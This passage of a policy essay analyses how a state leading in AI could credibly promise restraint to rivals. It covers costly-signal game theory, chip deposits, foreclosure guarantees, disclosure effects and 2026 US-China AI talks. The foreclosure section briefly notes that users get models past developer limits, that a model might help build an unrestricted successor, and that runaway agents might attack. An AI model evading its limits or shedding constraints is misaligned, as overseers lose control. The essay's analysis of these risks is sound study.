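An American promise would also have to cover private companies, which build the country's most advanced AI. Rivals may see little difference between these companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

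### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action whose cost either reveals a state's aims or changes what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest compare four kinds in their game between a lagging state and a leading state that may be restrained or aggressive. The leading state sends a signal of size m. If the lagging state launches a preventive attack, each side loses c. If it holds back, an aggressive leading state would gain V_D by using its decisive strategic advantage, and the lagging state would lose V_B, which is more than c. A restrained leading state would gain nothing by using that advantage.

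| Signal | When the leading state pays | AI example | Can it make restraint credible in the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Setting up a research programme to make AI models respect sovereignty | No |
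| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that programme every year | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize them | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

Suppose that c is 0.2 and V_D is 0.5. A restrained state would pay at most 0.2 to prevent an attack, while an aggressive one would pay up to 0.7 because it also expects to gain 0.5 later. An aggressive state will therefore pay any cost that a restrained one will, so sunk and instalment costs can't separate the two. Mobilising troops can show resolve because a bluffer may find it too costly, but when a state promises restraint, a liar has the most to gain from being believed. The research programme in the table is also weak as a signal because developers and governments already want models to follow instructions and might fund the work anyway.

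Tying hands can succeed because a state incurs the penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 0.5, even an aggressive state does better to keep its word. Both kinds of state then make the promise, so the lagging state never learns which kind it faces. The penalty still prevents war because it removes the temptation to break the promise.

Patell and Guest find one case in which the promise reveals aggressive states. An aggressive state might fear that its rival will catch up, and so prefer an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. If the penalty is at least V_D + c, or 0.7 here, such a state refuses to make the promise. The refusal reveals that it is aggressive, and the lagging state attacks it.

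It is hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over war and covert action, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled disarming attack could fall outside that definition, because it could be over in a day without any soldiers taking part.

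A deposit of chips could back a promise even if nobody would disapprove of breaking it. The United States could leave the chips abroad indefinitely because it could keep using them remotely. If the deposit had a fixed return date, an aggressive state could wait until it had its assets back before acting. The state might try to recover the chips by force, but the holder could destroy them at the first sign of trouble, so the state would have to attack the holder and its own rival at the same time. It is still unclear how large a deposit would have to be to outweigh the gains from dominance, or whether any American government would agree to one that large.

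All these results assume that the leading state's aims stay the same. If a restrained government may turn aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, the lagging state keeps the peace only if:

p ≤ c/V_B

If the lagging state would lose 0.2 from war and 2 from its rival's dominance, it will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance that the rival's aims later turn aggressive. Patell and Guest present such a change as a threat to tying hands too, but their earlier condition suggests that a penalty of at least V_D would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later. A change of aims is most dangerous when the lagging state is relying on the character of the people in power, or when new leaders value dominance more than the penalty allowed for. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but this is less reassuring than a penalty that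 would bind their successors.

### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible for the leading state to use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival. For example, its AI models might refuse to design a weapon for disarming another country, even if the government asked. A lagging state that was sure the guarantee would hold would not need to trust anyone's intentions.

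Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users often get models to do things developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to confirm that the models it knew about were safe and that the leading state had no others. Ruling out hidden models could require tracking much of the leading state's computing power, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to pass its limits on to the next, but point out that this would be dangerous if the limits were badly chosen. Developers need to be able to change a model's goals if they discover a fault.

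The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. Active shields, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as being able to fire only after an enemy attacks. Their owner would have an incentive to fake an attack so that they could fire, and its rival would have an incentive to hide a real one. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace would probably be harder to fool, because the limit depends only on the missile's location. Weapons with limits like these would also have to make up a large part of the leading state's arsenal, or it could attack with the rest.

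Patell and Guest also describe automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect a first strike by their owner. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement contained a milder version, under which a complaint of serious violations would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Iran could not stop those sanctions from returning in 2025, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to disable a penalty before it took effect.

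### How disclosure raises the price of reassurance

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about restraint when the lagging state is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that its rival will get one, or that its rival would use one against it. A promise then only has to reduce the overall danger enough to make war the worse choice, even if some fear of misuse remains.

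The same invented numbers show how much this helps. Let q be the probability the lagging state assigns to its rival getting a decisive strategic advantage, and x the probability it assigns to the rival misusing that advantage once it has it. The lagging state would lose 0.2 from war and 2 from misuse, so it keeps the peace if 2qx is no more than 0.2.

| Belief that the rival will get the advantage | Highest chance of misuse the lagging state will tolerate |
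|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose the lagging state puts the chance of misuse at 30 per cent. If it thinks the advantage is only 25 per cent likely, it stays at peace. If test results from its rival's laboratories raise that estimate to 80 per cent, it attacks, although it has learned nothing new about its rival's intentions. To prevent the attack, the leading state would have to lower the lagging state's estimate of the chance of misuse from 30 to 12.5 per cent. Diplomatic assurances that were enough before the disclosure might no longer prevent an attack.

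Disclosure can also make reassurance harder by showing that the advantage would be worth more than the lagging state had thought. A penalty that seemed large enough to hold the leading state to its promise may then look too small. But evidence that the lead is temporary would make reassurance easier, because the promise would need to last only until the lagging state caught up.

Trying to reassure rivals can itself reveal a lead. If the Pentagon adopted special rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Patell and Guest accept this risk but think the benefits are probably greater, because the rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive strategic advantage was coming.

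### Other ways to change the bargain

Restraint limits how the leading state uses its growing power but doesn't reduce the shift in power itself. Other proposals would reduce the shift, make a strike less rewarding, or make peace more valuable to the lagging state.

Katzke and Futerman propose that states avoid the shift in power by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They argue that a state can race towards it without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Disclosing a large lead could remove all three conditions.

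They call the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, racing against each other 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because the winner might lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI. With these payoffs, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so reliable inspections could be enough to stop the race.

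If racing alone were worth 4, each state would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worry about this case in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that states are likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. Inspections can show whether a rival is racing, but they can't convince a government that winning would be dangerous, so an agreement would also need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. A state with a known lead may be the hardest to persuade, because it expects to win. It would give up less by slowing down than by stopping, and in Powell's model smaller steps give the two sides time to adjust their bargain.

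In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would support the promises with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres. Resilience lowers the value of a strike, and investing enough to keep up limits the shift in power. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

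Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. A state can also most easily promise not to attack when it feels safe, but it has the most reason to break that promise when it learns it is about to fall far behind. He answers that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country will face a sudden, complete defeat. He concedes that a single sharp threshold could change this. His plan therefore looks most reliable when preventive war is already least likely.

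Frelinger and Mueller propose Rideout, a strategy of resilience and defence, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They liken it to the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy makes attacking America less worthwhile if America leads, and makes peace easier to accept if America falls behind.

But these preparations take time, and a rival may notice them. If the lagging state expects the leading state's data centres to be out of reach in two years, it has a reason to attack them now. Protecting a lead can therefore create the kind of closing window that leads to preventive war. Some of the defences would also have to work against weapons that nobody has yet invented.

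Sharing the benefits of AI early would increase what the lagging state gets from peace. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that comes second still gets a payoff as AI spreads to it, so raising that payoff makes losing the race less bad. Sharing could also help where concessions made in advance are not enough. In the two-period example, when the leading state's war value was due to rise to 0.9, giving the lagging state all of today's prize still left it 0.04 worse off than attacking. New medicines worth 0.05 to it today would close that gap, provided that it would not get them if it attacked.

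A leading state can't easily take back the formula for a medicine once it has shared it, but it can cut off access to a model or a rented data centre, so continued access is another promise about the future. The larger objection to sharing is that the most valuable items, such as advanced chips and capable models, could also strengthen a rival's armed forces.

American policy is moving away from sharing. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Trump administration introduced a rule in November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few because it was developing its own. A rival may not value a benefit that makes it depend on the country it fears.

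### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has been suspicious of American offers to limit AI before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap". A promise that bound only the United States might be less suspect, because China would have to give up only the option of attacking.

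That November, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks on an emergency channel resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit itself produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

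Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models and said the two sides would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. As of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

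Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

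By the end of November 2026, none of these arrangements appeared to bind either government. They were political undertakings, and neither side had announced inspections or a penalty for breaking them. Even if both sides kept the understanding on human control, it would not be restraint in Patell and Guest's sense, because a president could personally order an attack that AI had made possible.

The incident channel addresses an information problem. It could keep one government from mistaking a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent for a deliberate one, but it sets no limits on what a leading state may do with its power. Exchanging testing methods might make a lead easier to measure, which could increase the need for such limits.

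Regular meetings could still help make stronger commitments possible. Patell and Guest note that meetings give a rival fresh evidence of a government's current aims, and let the leading state see whether its rival believes its assurances. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. One reason he gave was that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That belief makes an agreement harder to reach, but it also gives China less reason to attack.
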